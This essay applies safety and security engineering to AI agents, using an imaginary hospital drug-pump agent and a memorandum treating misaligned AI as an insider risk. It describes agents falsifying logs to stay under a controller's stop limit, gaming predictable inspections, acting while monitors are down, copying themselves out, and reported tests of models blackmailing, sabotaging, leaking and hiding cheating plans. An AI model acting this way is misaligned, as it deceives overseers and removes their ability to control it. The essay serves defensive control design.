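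Barrett and colleagues tried their framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and they found it easy to apply. This shows that the framework can organize known worries about AI, but not that it would prevent an accident. They left out groups of AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves and AI systems that act as controllers. They also acknowledge that AI may differ from a human organization in its speed and in how strongly it optimizes, and they leave open whether the framework works for an AI at least as capable as people. They say that if no control structure could work for such a system, applying the framework might at least convince its designers not to build it.

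### When the agent acts on its controllers

Leveson and Thomas's diagrams place those with more authority higher up. An agent is below its engineer, who is below the safety team, with the company's leadership, the regulator and the public further up. In 2026, someone who had modelled loss-of-control risk at Britain's AI Safety Institute questioned this hierarchy in an essay, *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book on STAMP. The essayist recommends the book and uses its diagrams, but argues that AI can "act back on any level of this supposed control hierarchy", which potentially makes controlling it a security problem.

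An agent could, for example, tamper with the logs its developer relies on, help someone lobby against the regulator, or influence what the public believes. An agent that copied itself to an outside computer would no longer be connected to the developer by any arrow in the diagram.

One of the essayist's examples doesn't require a hostile AI. As companies automate their research, they have fewer employees who might notice a problem or report it to outsiders. The leadership then hears less about the agents just as it comes to depend on them more. The essayist expects loss of control to develop through such vicious cycles, in which each weakened control makes the next easier to weaken, rather than through a single event.

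A defender of STAMP could answer that the method already allows for influence from below. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to derive the hazard that a system might influence the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it. They also derived a matching constraint that people must create and maintain those tests, tools and data independently of the system. This is a good answer because it shows that the diagram can lead analysts to the problem.

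But analysts have to draw the connection first. The hospital agent's official feedback is the log, and an analyst who considers only the log will miss any other influence the agent has on the pharmacist. The agent may also write the software that displays the log, draft the summary her manager reads and answer her questions about the new dosing rules. Analysts should therefore identify everything that reaches each controller from the agent, by any route, and draw those arrows too.

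### False reports and predictable checks

STPA can easily represent false feedback, since a wrong process model is one of its main explanations for accidents. The difficulty is that an agent can choose its report to suit the person reading it.

Suppose the pharmacist wants to stop the agent when more than 4% of its settings are wrong. If the log loses half of the errors at random, she can correct by stopping the agent when the log shows more than 2%. Now suppose the agent writes the log, gains from continuing and has learned her rule. It can report 1.9% however many settings are wrong. If she lowers the limit to 1%, it can report 0.9%. No correction based on the log's past accuracy will help, because the report depends on her limit.

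She needs a measurement that the agent can't alter, such as a record that each pump sends directly to her. Leveson and Thomas allow feedback to bypass intermediate levels, so their diagram can show where this connection should go, but not how well it must be protected.

The agent may also learn to predict its controller. Leveson and Thomas allow a controller's process model to include beliefs about other controllers, and Barrett and colleagues say that an AI may have a model of the person in charge of it. Suppose the pharmacist inspects ten pumps every night and always picks the ten nearest her office. An agent that has learned this can get those ten right and neglect the rest. If she instead picks ten at random and 12 of the 120 are wrong, she has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of them, even if the agent knows how she chooses.

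An STPA diagram can show that the agent predicts her, but analysts can't use it to calculate the 67% or work out what the agent would do about it. Leveson and Thomas say their control structures are not simulations. Analysts could use something like adversarial risk analysis for the calculation.

### Can a list of scenarios keep up with search?

The four kinds of unsafe control action may be complete, but the list of scenarios that could cause them is not, and Young and Leveson accept that nobody can prove such a list complete. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five. One scenario may cover many of these sequences, but a team that has written 250 scenarios shouldn't expect to have thought of everything an agent could find.

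The best reply is that a good constraint makes much of the list unnecessary. A mechanical stop that prevents a pump from delivering more than 10 milligrams an hour rules out every sequence that would lead to a higher dose, including those nobody imagined. Yudkowsky asks for something similar in a secure design, which has to withstand every available attack. This approach works as long as the agent can't change the stop and the constraint describes the harm correctly. The 10-milligram limit doesn't do so for a patient who needs 2 milligrams an hour, because the pump could still deliver 9.

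Analysts could also search for the remaining harm by giving another program a simulated hospital and rewarding it for producing the hazard by any route. They could then add what it finds to their scenarios. Finding nothing would be only moderately reassuring, because the real agent may search for longer or have information that the simulation left out.

The list of scenarios also goes out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5, so a three-month analysis of Opus 5's behaviour would have ended after Opus 5.5 came out. The limit on the pumps would still be valid, because the pumps hadn't changed. A hospital with little time for analysis should therefore set such limits first and repeat the search for scenarios whenever it changes the model.

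## What security engineering adds

An STPA diagram does not show how well the hospital must protect the pharmacist's reports from the agent. Security engineers routinely deal with that question. They assume an opponent is looking for gaps, so most of their methods do without at least one of the five assumptions behind accident-based practice.

### Threat models stated by capability

The NRC tells nuclear plants what kind of attackers they must be able to stop, rather than estimating how likely an armed raid is. Its *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of an adversary's type, composition and capabilities. US rules have included such descriptions since 1979, according to the NRC, and its *Threat Assessment* lists two, one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material.

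The sabotage rule, which FindLaw reproduces, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and know enough to identify the equipment they need to reach. They may come through several entrances at once and have help from an insider, either a passive one who only gives them information or an active one who disables alarms or joins the fighting. As the NRC (2007) explains, each plant builds its own defence plans from this description and must defend against the attackers with "high assurance".

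Security engineering describes attackers who know where to strike, so it does not assume that faults occur independently of weaknesses in the defences. The nearest high-reliability practice, preoccupation with failure, also has people imagine failures that nobody has seen. But it includes no guidance on how capable an opponent to imagine, so they may stop when they run out of ideas.

Someone still has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. In the 1990s the NRC assumed a team of three with one passive insider, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nineteen hijackers took part in the attacks of September 2001. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that when the NRC later revised its rule, it declined to make plants defend against groups of 19 or deliberate crashes of large aircraft. It left active defence against aircraft to the military and other agencies.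 That division of labour may be sensible, but attackers can still choose a method that plants aren't required to defend against.

A capability-based threat model for the hospital's agent would state which files it can change, how fast it works and whether it can exchange messages with its copies. The copies are easy to overlook. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, in their 2014 guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cite a survey in which most nuclear security experts called a single insider a highly credible threat. None said the same of a group of insiders, although such groups committed about 10% of the crimes in one database. A hospital that runs 20 copies of an agent should plan for a group from the start.

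### Defences that the opponent knows about

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Smith's *Security Design Principles* quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system." Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is easy to change. Alice's authentication code follows this principle, since Eve can know how Alice computes it and still can't forge it without k.

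Kerckhoffs's principle is useful for tests too. If the warehouse moves its speed camera to a random place every night, the location works like a key, and drivers can know the method without knowing where to slow down.

Developers can ask whether a safety test would still work if the model had read a description of it. The model may have read one, because the published text it learns from may include papers about such tests. A test that would still work relies less on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Running tests at random times helps only if they also look like real work.

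Open design means that a system's security doesn't depend on keeping its design secret. High-reliability organizations have no close equivalent, because equipment such as a valve can't learn when it will be inspected. Their nearest practice is to employ reviewers with different kinds of training, which resembles open design in letting more people look for flaws.

The NRC's proposed rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2005), keeps part of the threat description secret by leaving the attackers' detailed attributes to documents that the public can't read. Kerckhoffs might not have objected, because his principle doesn't require anyone to publish a defence. But a plant that could stop at most three attackers would depend partly on outsiders not knowing that number, and an insider might know it anyway.

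### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave eight design principles for shared computers. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious.

The best-known principle is least privilege, which gives each user and program only the permissions its job requires. The hospital's agent, for example, needed permission to write pump software but not to edit the test log. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principle mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors, so a safety engineer can adopt it without suspecting anyone. With an AI agent, it also reduces the need to assume that the adaptive part is trying to keep the system safe. Deference to expertise, the related high-reliability practice, also matches authority to the problem at hand, but it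 usually gives the expert more authority.

Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, even during start-up and maintenance. If the hospital's computer checks permissions only once an hour, a permission that the pharmacist withdraws just after a check keeps working for almost an hour. In that time, a clerk who makes one change a minute can make about 60 more changes, and an agent that makes ten a second can make about 36,000. Complete mediation matters for systems that search for loopholes because a single unchecked route is enough for them. The closest high-reliability principle is sensitivity to operations, though no control-room crew could check every action.

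Smith considers complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because modern networks spread each decision across several devices. An email may pass through a packet filter, a virus scanner and a spam filter, none of which makes the whole decision. The principle may be more practical for an agent that can act only through a few tools.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that even under complete mediation, actions that are each authorized can do harm in combination. An agent allowed to approve orders of up to £1,000 can spend £10,000 by approving ten of them, and each order will pass its check. The hospital can also limit the total, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

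A system with fail-safe defaults refuses every action that nobody has specifically permitted. If an engineer forgets to permit a necessary action, the agent can't do its job and somebody complains. If the system instead allows everything except a list of forbidden actions, an engineer can leave a dangerous action off the list and everything will seem to work. Fail-safe defaults therefore make omissions visible, which helps an organization that wants to learn from small failures. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough to inspect, because ordinary use doesn't reveal an unwanted way in.

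### Two people to start, one to stop

Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Smith shows the two separate padlocks on the drawer that held the launch codes for a Titan nuclear missile. The two-person rule applies this to people, so no single mistake, deception or betrayal is enough to defeat the protection.

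The two-person rule does not assume that every individual acts in good faith, but it still depends on the two people failing independently. In 2004, the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, thieves took the families of two managers hostage and got away with £26 million.

High-reliability organizations let anyone halt operations, which may look like the opposite of a two-person rule. The two fit together well if the hospital requires two people to start something dangerous and only one to stop it. Suppose two people each fail to notice 10% of problems, independently. If either can stop the agent alone, they both miss the problem 1% of the time. If both have to agree, the stop fails 19% of the time:

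1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

In the STPA example, getting a doctor's approval took nine of the 20 minutes before the agent stopped. The pharmacist should be able to stop the agent by herself, and the hospital can ask for the doctor's approval before the agent restarts.

### Paying people to find failures

For years, the guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, performed extremely well in mock attacks, and their employer received $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2004 a government inspector found that managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would choose, and replacing weaker guards with better ones for the exercises. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag gear so that simulated shots wouldn't count against them. These people were exploiting loopholes in the test, much as the boat did by circling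 in its lagoon.

The bonuses went to people who benefited when the defence looked good, whereas a red team succeeds by getting in. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide recommends hiring creative people with a hacker's mindset for this work. It also quotes security researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, who consider an assessment worthless if it finds few vulnerabilities or none. That standard is a little unfair to a defence that really has few flaws, but a clean result means little if nobody had a reason to search hard.

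Red teams search for the conditions under which a system fails, rather than assuming that ordinary tests are enough. High-reliability organizations hold adversarial reviews for a similar purpose, as part of their reluctance to simplify. Their reviewers may be colleagues of the designers, though, and Yudkowsky warns that people are reluctant to look hard for flaws in their own designs. He wants outside experts to examine the designs and even small anomalies to be taken seriously. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD, for instance, treat any bug that crashes it as a security flaw. He compares this with NASA, which wouldn't accept a space probe that crashes, even if it does so only when seven planets line up.

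Paying people to find failures can go wrong too. If a company pays £100 per flaw, its red team will earn more by reporting 50 trivial flaws than by spending a month on one serious one, so the payment has to depend on severity. Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that realistic tests of insider protections can endanger the testers or the plant, while tests that everyone knows about don't really test the system.

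### Planning for a breach that has already happened

In 2010 the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill for an earthquake combined with a nuclear accident. The nuclear regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. A year later an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima, where the plant's response plan had reportedly described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable". Bunn and Sagan use these examples to warn security managers against focusing only on prevention.

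Commitment to resilience, the nearest high-reliability principle, would also have favoured the original drill. Security engineers go further by assuming that an intruder has already got in, even when no alarm has sounded. They ask what the intruder could reach and for how long. If someone steals a 90-day password at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 12 hours for a one-day password. This planning doesn't depend on seeing small failures first.

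Twelve hours is still a long time for an agent that makes ten changes a second, so it also matters whether people can undo the damage. At a nuclear plant, the measures against sabotage are largely the same as those against accidents, such as restoring power and keeping the fuel under water. After a theft of nuclear material, people can do much less, because the material could be anywhere. Similarly, a hospital can restore altered dosing rules from a backup, but it can't take back patient records that an agent has sent to someone else.

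### Records that the monitored party cannot alter

A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't keep a thief out, but it forces him to damage the cabinet, so the owner learns of the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder used this example to explain why recording a breach can sometimes replace preventing it. They doubted this would work well on computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and change the record. Keeping logs has since become standard, as Smith notes, but their objection still applies if the attacker can edit the log.

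A partial remedy is to link the entries together. Let H be a public function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, such that nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The log gives its i-th entry eᵢ the fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so deleting entry 40 changes every later fingerprint. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the hospital has to send the fingerprints regularly to a machine the agent can't change and compare them later.

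This protects existing entries but doesn't reveal unrecorded events, so the hospital also needs entries from an independent source, such as the pumps. With both, it relies much less on the agent to leave visible traces of its small failures. The hospital can then base sensitivity to operations, the nearest high-reliability practice, on better evidence than the agent's own account.

Claims that a record is tamper-proof should be tested. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes a study of 120 types of seal used to show whether a container has been opened. The researchers defeated all 120 without leaving signs that the usual inspections would catch. They took about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware store.

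### Insiders

The organization that deploys an AI agent gives it an account and a job, so the agent doesn't need to break in. Security engineers call a person in that position an insider. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The unexplained valve opening at Doel 4 also looked like the work of an insider.

Insiders can learn how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, worked in counterintelligence. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him, and he avoided jobs that would have required a lie detector test. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault passed through two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays a building next door released enough radiation to set off the American monitor, so the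 institute switched that monitor off. Every employee knew which day would be best for a theft. An AI agent that works on a company's software may also learn how the company's defences work by doing its job.

Managers also find it hard to suspect people they trust. After death threats in 1984, the officer in charge of protecting Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, strengthened her security against attack from outside. That October, two of her own bodyguards, one of whom had served her for years, killed her. A company that has worked happily with an agent for months could make the same mistake.

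Warning signs often exist, but people have reasons to ignore them. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 after years of defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues. The army was short of officers and removing him would have been a lot of work, so every formal evaluation was positive. Two offices of a terrorism task force each believed the other was following his emails with an extremist. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour from 97% of them beforehand.

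Security engineers can learn from high-reliability organizations, which work hard to make it easy to report problems. An engineer who notices something odd in an agent's log has little reason to mention it if that would delay a launch and annoy colleagues.

Some insiders mean no harm. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant to show that it needed better security and to earn a reward. Bunn and Sagan criticize the International Atomic Energy Agency for defining an insider as an adversary who commits malicious acts, because that definition leaves out cases like his. Screening for loyalty wouldn't have stopped him. A definition that doesn't require malice suits AI agents better, because a company can apply it without first settling whether its agent is an adversary.

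### The proposal to treat AI models as insiders

In June 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network published *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum asking the US government to treat misaligned AI as an insider risk. The government's definition of an insider threat covers someone who uses authorized access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Pistillo and colleagues divide this definition into two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security, and argue that AI models now meet both.

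For access, Pistillo and colleagues point to models on the US military's classified networks and GenAI.mil, a military AI platform with over 1.3 million users. For harmful actions, they cite laboratory tests in which models leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In some tests, models also lied or secretly gave themselves more access. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these artificial tests don't show that models will do the same in real use, but add that models' ordinary mistakes can also reveal secrets.

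They then identify a gap. Most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models. They recommend that agencies do at least three things:

- test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work;
- monitor it continuously, and report and block harmful actions promptly;
- add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

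Agencies should also decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to withdraw a model's access, and how they would do so. The memorandum's approach is to keep checking reliability after purchase.

### Whether the two risks are indistinguishable

The memorandum goes further and calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The damage is the same, since a leaked document is just as public whoever leaked it, but the measures an agency can take against each risk are much less alike.

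The clearest difference is that a model can be copied. Suppose an agency thinks any given employee has a 0.1% chance of being a dangerous insider, and that a model has the same chance. It could employ 1,000 people or run 1,000 copies of the model.

| | 1,000 people, independent of each other | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous insiders | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that there are none | 37% | 99.9% |
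| Chance that all 1,000 are dangerous | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The average is the same, but the agency with people has an occasional thief, while the agency with copies has a small chance of losing everything at once. Real copies fall somewhere in between because their instructions and tasks differ. Still, when an employee is under suspicion, the usual response is to give the work to a colleague, and that doesn't help if the colleague is another copy.

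Agents also work much faster than people. Insider programmes look for debts, grievances and changes in behaviour, which may develop over months. An agent could do as much spying in an afternoon as a person does in a long career, so a monthly review would come too late. But an agency can record and examine every command an agent gives, which few employees would tolerate. Joshi and colleagues warn that intrusive controls can make staff feel distrusted and look for ways around them, though as far as anyone knows, agents don't resent being monitored.

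Deterrence probably works less well on AI agents than on people. Suppose a clerk could gain £10,000 from a theft but would lose the equivalent of £500,000 if convicted. Any chance of conviction above 2% should deter him, even if most of his work goes unchecked. An agent has no savings or freedom to lose, so checking 5% of its actions may catch 5% of the bad ones without discouraging the rest. Telling a model about the checks could help, since models behave better when they believe they are being tested, but developers would have to measure the effect. Deterrence can also fail on people, as it did with Hanssen, who was convinced that he would get away with it.

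A model has no criminal record or former employer to check, but developers can test it in 10,000 invented situations before deploying it, which no employer can do with an applicant. However, the model may recognize these situations as tests. Background checks on people are often weak too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and the man who stole enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 had been a trusted employee for years. A retrained model needs new checks even if it keeps the same name and permissions, much as a new employee would need them after taking over someone's badge.

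The recommendations still hold despite these objections, because no recommendation requires people and models to be alike. The first recommendation is even easier to follow with models. But an agency that took "functionally indistinguishable" literally might rely on deterrence and occasional reviews, or replace a bad agent with an identical copy.

### Limits of the security approach

Pistillo and colleagues say that the government has successfully dealt with insider threats from people. Bunn and Sagan's cases suggest that this is too generous, and the record of computer security isn't much better. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975 that attempts to penetrate many different shared computers had all shown that users could get at information without permission. Three years later, Schroeder and Needham published a protocol in which Gavin Lowe eventually found a flaw, so knowing the principles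 of security evidently doesn't guarantee a secure design.

Sometimes security fails for reasons that any safety engineer would recognize. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building full of weapons-grade uranium. More preoccupation with failure would have helped more than another fence. The detectors set off alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of looking. When the protesters hammered on the wall, guards inside assumed the noise was construction work.

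Models of human attackers may also fit AI agents badly. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss measuring a defence by the work needed to defeat it. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords of four letters. That may be enough against someone who has to type each one, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in less than half a second. An agent may keep trying long after a thief would have decided that the loot wasn't worth the work, because another attempt takes it very little effort and its training may have given it a goal that few thieves would have, such as deleting a crash report.

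Defining the threat by what the agent can do partly solves this problem, because the hospital doesn't need to know the agent's aims. But the hospital can't defend everything the agent can reach, so it still has to guess at those aims when it decides what to protect first. Joshi and colleagues make the same sort of guess about employees, but analysts have long experience of greed and resentment, and much less of aims that come from training.

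Finally, restricting an agent's access doesn't change its goals. The hospital can stop its agent from editing logs, reading patient records and contacting the pumps, but it has to let the agent write pump software, because that is the agent's job. Some of that software could be bad, and reviewers have to find it. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't aim to do harm, with physical and technical barriers as a precaution in case it does. He doubts that any barrier would hold against a system far more intelligent than people. Barriers can limit much of the damage that today's less capable agents do, but the hospital would still be better off with an agent whose goal was to make the pumps work.

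## Where safety practice and security practice conflict

Barriers can also cause harm. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot kept the door locked and deliberately put the aircraft into a descent. For more than six minutes people outside asked to come in, knocked, and finally struck the door, which could withstand gunfire. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps and all 150 people on board died.

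*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French air accident investigator BEA, explains the cockpit door's design. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators around the world required strong cockpit doors that pilots could lock from inside. In case a pilot collapsed alone in this cockpit, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code that would unlock the door after 15 seconds without an answer. But a conscious pilot could keep the door locked, since a hijacker might have forced the code out of a flight attendant.

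The designers assumed that a conscious pilot would try to keep the passengers safe. An American team that advised on the doors had judged the safety risks small compared with the risk of another hijacking. BEA largely agreed, and still thought an attack from the cabin was the greater threat. It considered fingerprint locks, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and a toilet inside the secure area, but recommended none of them because each would weaken security or cost more for little benefit.

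### A second person in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. A flight attendant could stay in the cockpit while one pilot was away, and open the door if necessary. This resembles the two-person rule in security, but it also lets one more person into the most sensitive part of the aircraft. A second person also may not prevent a crash. In crashes in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, a second pilot was in the cockpit and couldn't overcome the captain's actions.

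In early 2016 EASA asked airlines, unions, regulators and crew about its recommendation to have two people in the cockpit. *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports 3,784 participants, 86% of them individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also made a weighted count of 268 answers. Of these, 165 didn't consider the measure effective and appropriate, and 81 did. People who saw new risks in it most often mentioned harm to security. That July EASA left the decision to each airline.

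Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, required a second person in the cockpit but later changed the procedure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville had a seizure just after the captain left the cockpit. *Single Pilot Operations?*, from Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), attributes the seizure to an undiagnosed neurological condition. The aircraft landed safely in Madrid with 205 people on board.

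EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the two-person recommendation in May 2026, though airlines still don't have to follow it. The agency cites experience from the United States, China and Japan, where the practice is compulsory, and from European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. It concludes that the practice hasn't created safety risks greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. This is better evidence than the agency had in 2015, three days after a crash, or in 2016, when it relied largely on opinions.

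### Failing open and failing closed

A lock fails open if it unlocks when something breaks, and fails closed if it stays locked. Safety engineers usually want a fire exit to fail open, while security engineers want a vault to fail closed. The Germanwings cockpit door had to do both. It unlocked if its power failed or if nobody inside answered the emergency code, but it stayed locked if the pilot inside refused entry.

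An AI lab has to make the same choice about the program that monitors an agent. If the monitor crashes, the agent can carry on unobserved or it can stop. Even if the monitor is down only 1% of the time and misses only about 1% of the agent's actions, an agent that can tell when the monitor is down, and gains from being unobserved, may do the worst things in that 1%. With an untrusted agent it is therefore safer to fail closed, so that the agent stops whenever the monitor does.

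Stopping can do harm too. If the imaginary hospital's agent controlled the drug pumps directly, stopping everything would leave patients without their drugs. The hospital could instead have the two parts fail differently, so that the pumps keep running on their last approved settings while the agent loses its power to change them. This works only if the hospital has arranged beforehand for the pumps to run without the agent for a while.

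Safety and security practice still conflict when the suspect is software. The conflict is a little weaker because locking out a software agent doesn't endanger it in the way that a locked exit can kill the person behind it.

### Reporting without blame

Safety managers want people to admit their errors and illnesses, and Reason's decision tree helps to assure staff that they can. Security managers, by contrast, look for people who are hiding something. The Germanwings co-pilot had recovered from severe depression in 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. When he fell ill again in December 2014, the rules depended on him telling an aviation doctor.

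He didn't, and the BEA thinks he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and he had no insurance against a long-term loss of income. His illness may also have affected his judgement. Other doctors knew about it, and one recommended hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but none of them told the authorities. Under German law, a doctor who broke confidentiality could face up to a year in prison, and the law didn't clearly define the exception for imminent danger.

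One response is to treat pilots with more suspicion, by giving them all psychiatric tests and requiring doctors to report concerns. Canada, Norway and Israel require such reports. BEA asked for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and for closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness. Most of the specialists it consulted thought that extensive testing of all pilots would achieve little, partly because patients can hide symptoms. BEA also wanted to make it easier for pilots to disclose an illness, through financial protection, support from other pilots, and supervised treatment that lets them return to work. It warned that carrying out only some of its recommendations could be counterproductive.

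An airline that ends pilots' careers when they report depression can learn of fewer cases than a more lenient airline, even if its tests are stricter. In a made-up example, 100 pilots at each airline develop depression. At the first, 20 report it and strict tests find 30% of the other 80, so the airline learns of 44 cases. At the lenient airline, 70 report it and light checks find 10% of the other 30, so it learns of 73. The result would be different if few pilots reported their illness under any conditions, so the lenient airline still needs some checks.

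The conflict between encouraging people to report mistakes and watching for sabotage eases most when the suspect is software. An AI lab can promise its engineers fair treatment when they report that they approved a bad change, and still record every command an AI agent gives, look for sabotage and withdraw the agent's access at any time. This monitoring doesn't require anyone to suspect a colleague, and the agent has no career to protect.

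Some of the conflict remains, because a log of what an agent did also records what its engineers told it to do. If managers use that log to rate the engineers, some of them will find ways to keep their mistakes out of it. The lab would do better to use the log only for investigating incidents. The lab also still has human insiders, one of whom could do damage and blame the agent.

Even the agent's own reports need some protection from penalties. When OpenAI's researchers penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it stopped writing them down and often went on cheating. A lab that penalizes an agent for everything it admits may teach it to admit less.

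### Publishing what went wrong

Airlines learn from each other's accidents because investigators publish what they find. The report on flight 9525 describes in some detail how the door's lock works. Pilots and designers need this information, but a hijacker might also use it. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) points out that the open argument required for safety certification also shows attackers the system's weaknesses.

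Safety engineers can't check the side effects of a security measure that is kept secret from them. Contractors for EASA studied such side effects in *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, and they had to keep the sensitive parts out of the public version. *Interconnected Safety and Security Risk Management*, which summarizes later work on the same project, lists the division between classified and unclassified data among the barriers that people in the industry described.

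A detailed account of how an agent got around its limits would help other labs fix the same weakness, but it could also end up in the training data for future models, including those of the lab that published it. Anthropic's experiment on cheating gives some reason for concern, because its researchers began by training a model on documents that described ways to cheat. They did so because they wanted the model to learn the tricks. A few incident reports among billions of pages would probably have much less effect, though perhaps not zero.

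Labs could put an agreed marker in their reports so that developers can filter the reports out of training data. This helps only if every developer filters them, and an agent with web access could still find a report while it works. It seems better to publish what failed, how people discovered it and what harm it did, and to give the exact steps only to those who have to repair the fault.

Privacy is less of an obstacle when investigating software. Medical confidentiality and court cases kept BEA from some of the information it wanted about earlier events, but an AI agent has no medical records to protect. Secrecy about weaknesses is a harder problem with AI, because a model may be trained on the report that describes them, whereas a burglar would have to find it.

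### Patching before testing

In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that locks files and demands payment, spread through British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Some of the vulnerable equipment, such as scanners, ran software that only the suppliers could update.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike showed the opposite danger when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines had to be repaired by hand.

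Safety engineers want to analyse a change before anyone installs it, while security engineers want to install it before an attacker exploits the vulnerability it fixes. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches can come out in less time than it takes to repeat the safety analysis of a whole system.

Whether the hospital should wait to install the patch depends on who else knows about the gap. Suppose ten days of testing would cut the chance of a harmful patch from 2% to 0.5%, and an attack would do about as much damage as a bad patch. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, waiting is worthwhile because it adds about 1 percentage point of risk and removes 1.5. If criminals have started using the gap and the chance is 1% a day, waiting adds almost 10 points, and the hospital should install the patch at once. The case for hurrying is even stronger if an agent has already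 found the gap and gains from using it.

An AI lab can avoid part of this choice by removing a permission immediately and retraining the model later. Removing an agent's access to a database requires some testing, but far less than retraining the model does. The lab can also restore the previous model within minutes if the new one goes wrong, which an airline can't do with a redesigned door. But restoring the previous model also brings back its faults, so the conflict remains.

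### Managing the overlap

The nuclear industry has dealt with these conflicts for decades. In 2010 the International Nuclear Safety Group published *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24). Many measures serve both safety and security. A thick concrete containment building, for instance, keeps radioactive material in and attackers out. But barriers that delay an intruder can also delay an operator who has to close a valve by hand, or staff trying to escape. INSAG-24 advises plants and regulators to coordinate safety and security so that neither undermines the other. Since 2009 the NRC has required American plants to check for such conflicts before changing their equipment or security, and to report any they find to the people concerned.

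Coordinating safety and security doesn't require a single analysis of both, though several researchers have tried to create one. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) compares seven such methods. In one of them, analysts draw a tree of the failures that could lead to an accident and add attacks as further branches. Failures get a probability and attacks get a rating, so a path to an accident that involves both gets a pair of values. The analysts may then have to compare (1 in 10,000, medium) with (1 in 1,000, low), and they can't calculate which is worse. Only one of the seven methods includes judging whether a risk is acceptable.

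Johnson and Kelly propose independent co-assurance instead. A safety team and a security team each use their own methods to build an argument that the system is good enough. The teams agree on common terms and on when during development they must exchange information. They also record links between the two arguments, so that when one changes, they can see which parts of the other to review.

At the hospital, the safety argument might include the claim that no pump gets a wrong setting because a pharmacist approves each change. If the security team discovers that the agent can edit the list of approvals, the safety team learns through the link that its claim no longer holds. In a merged document, the same discovery might only raise a score from 6 to 8.

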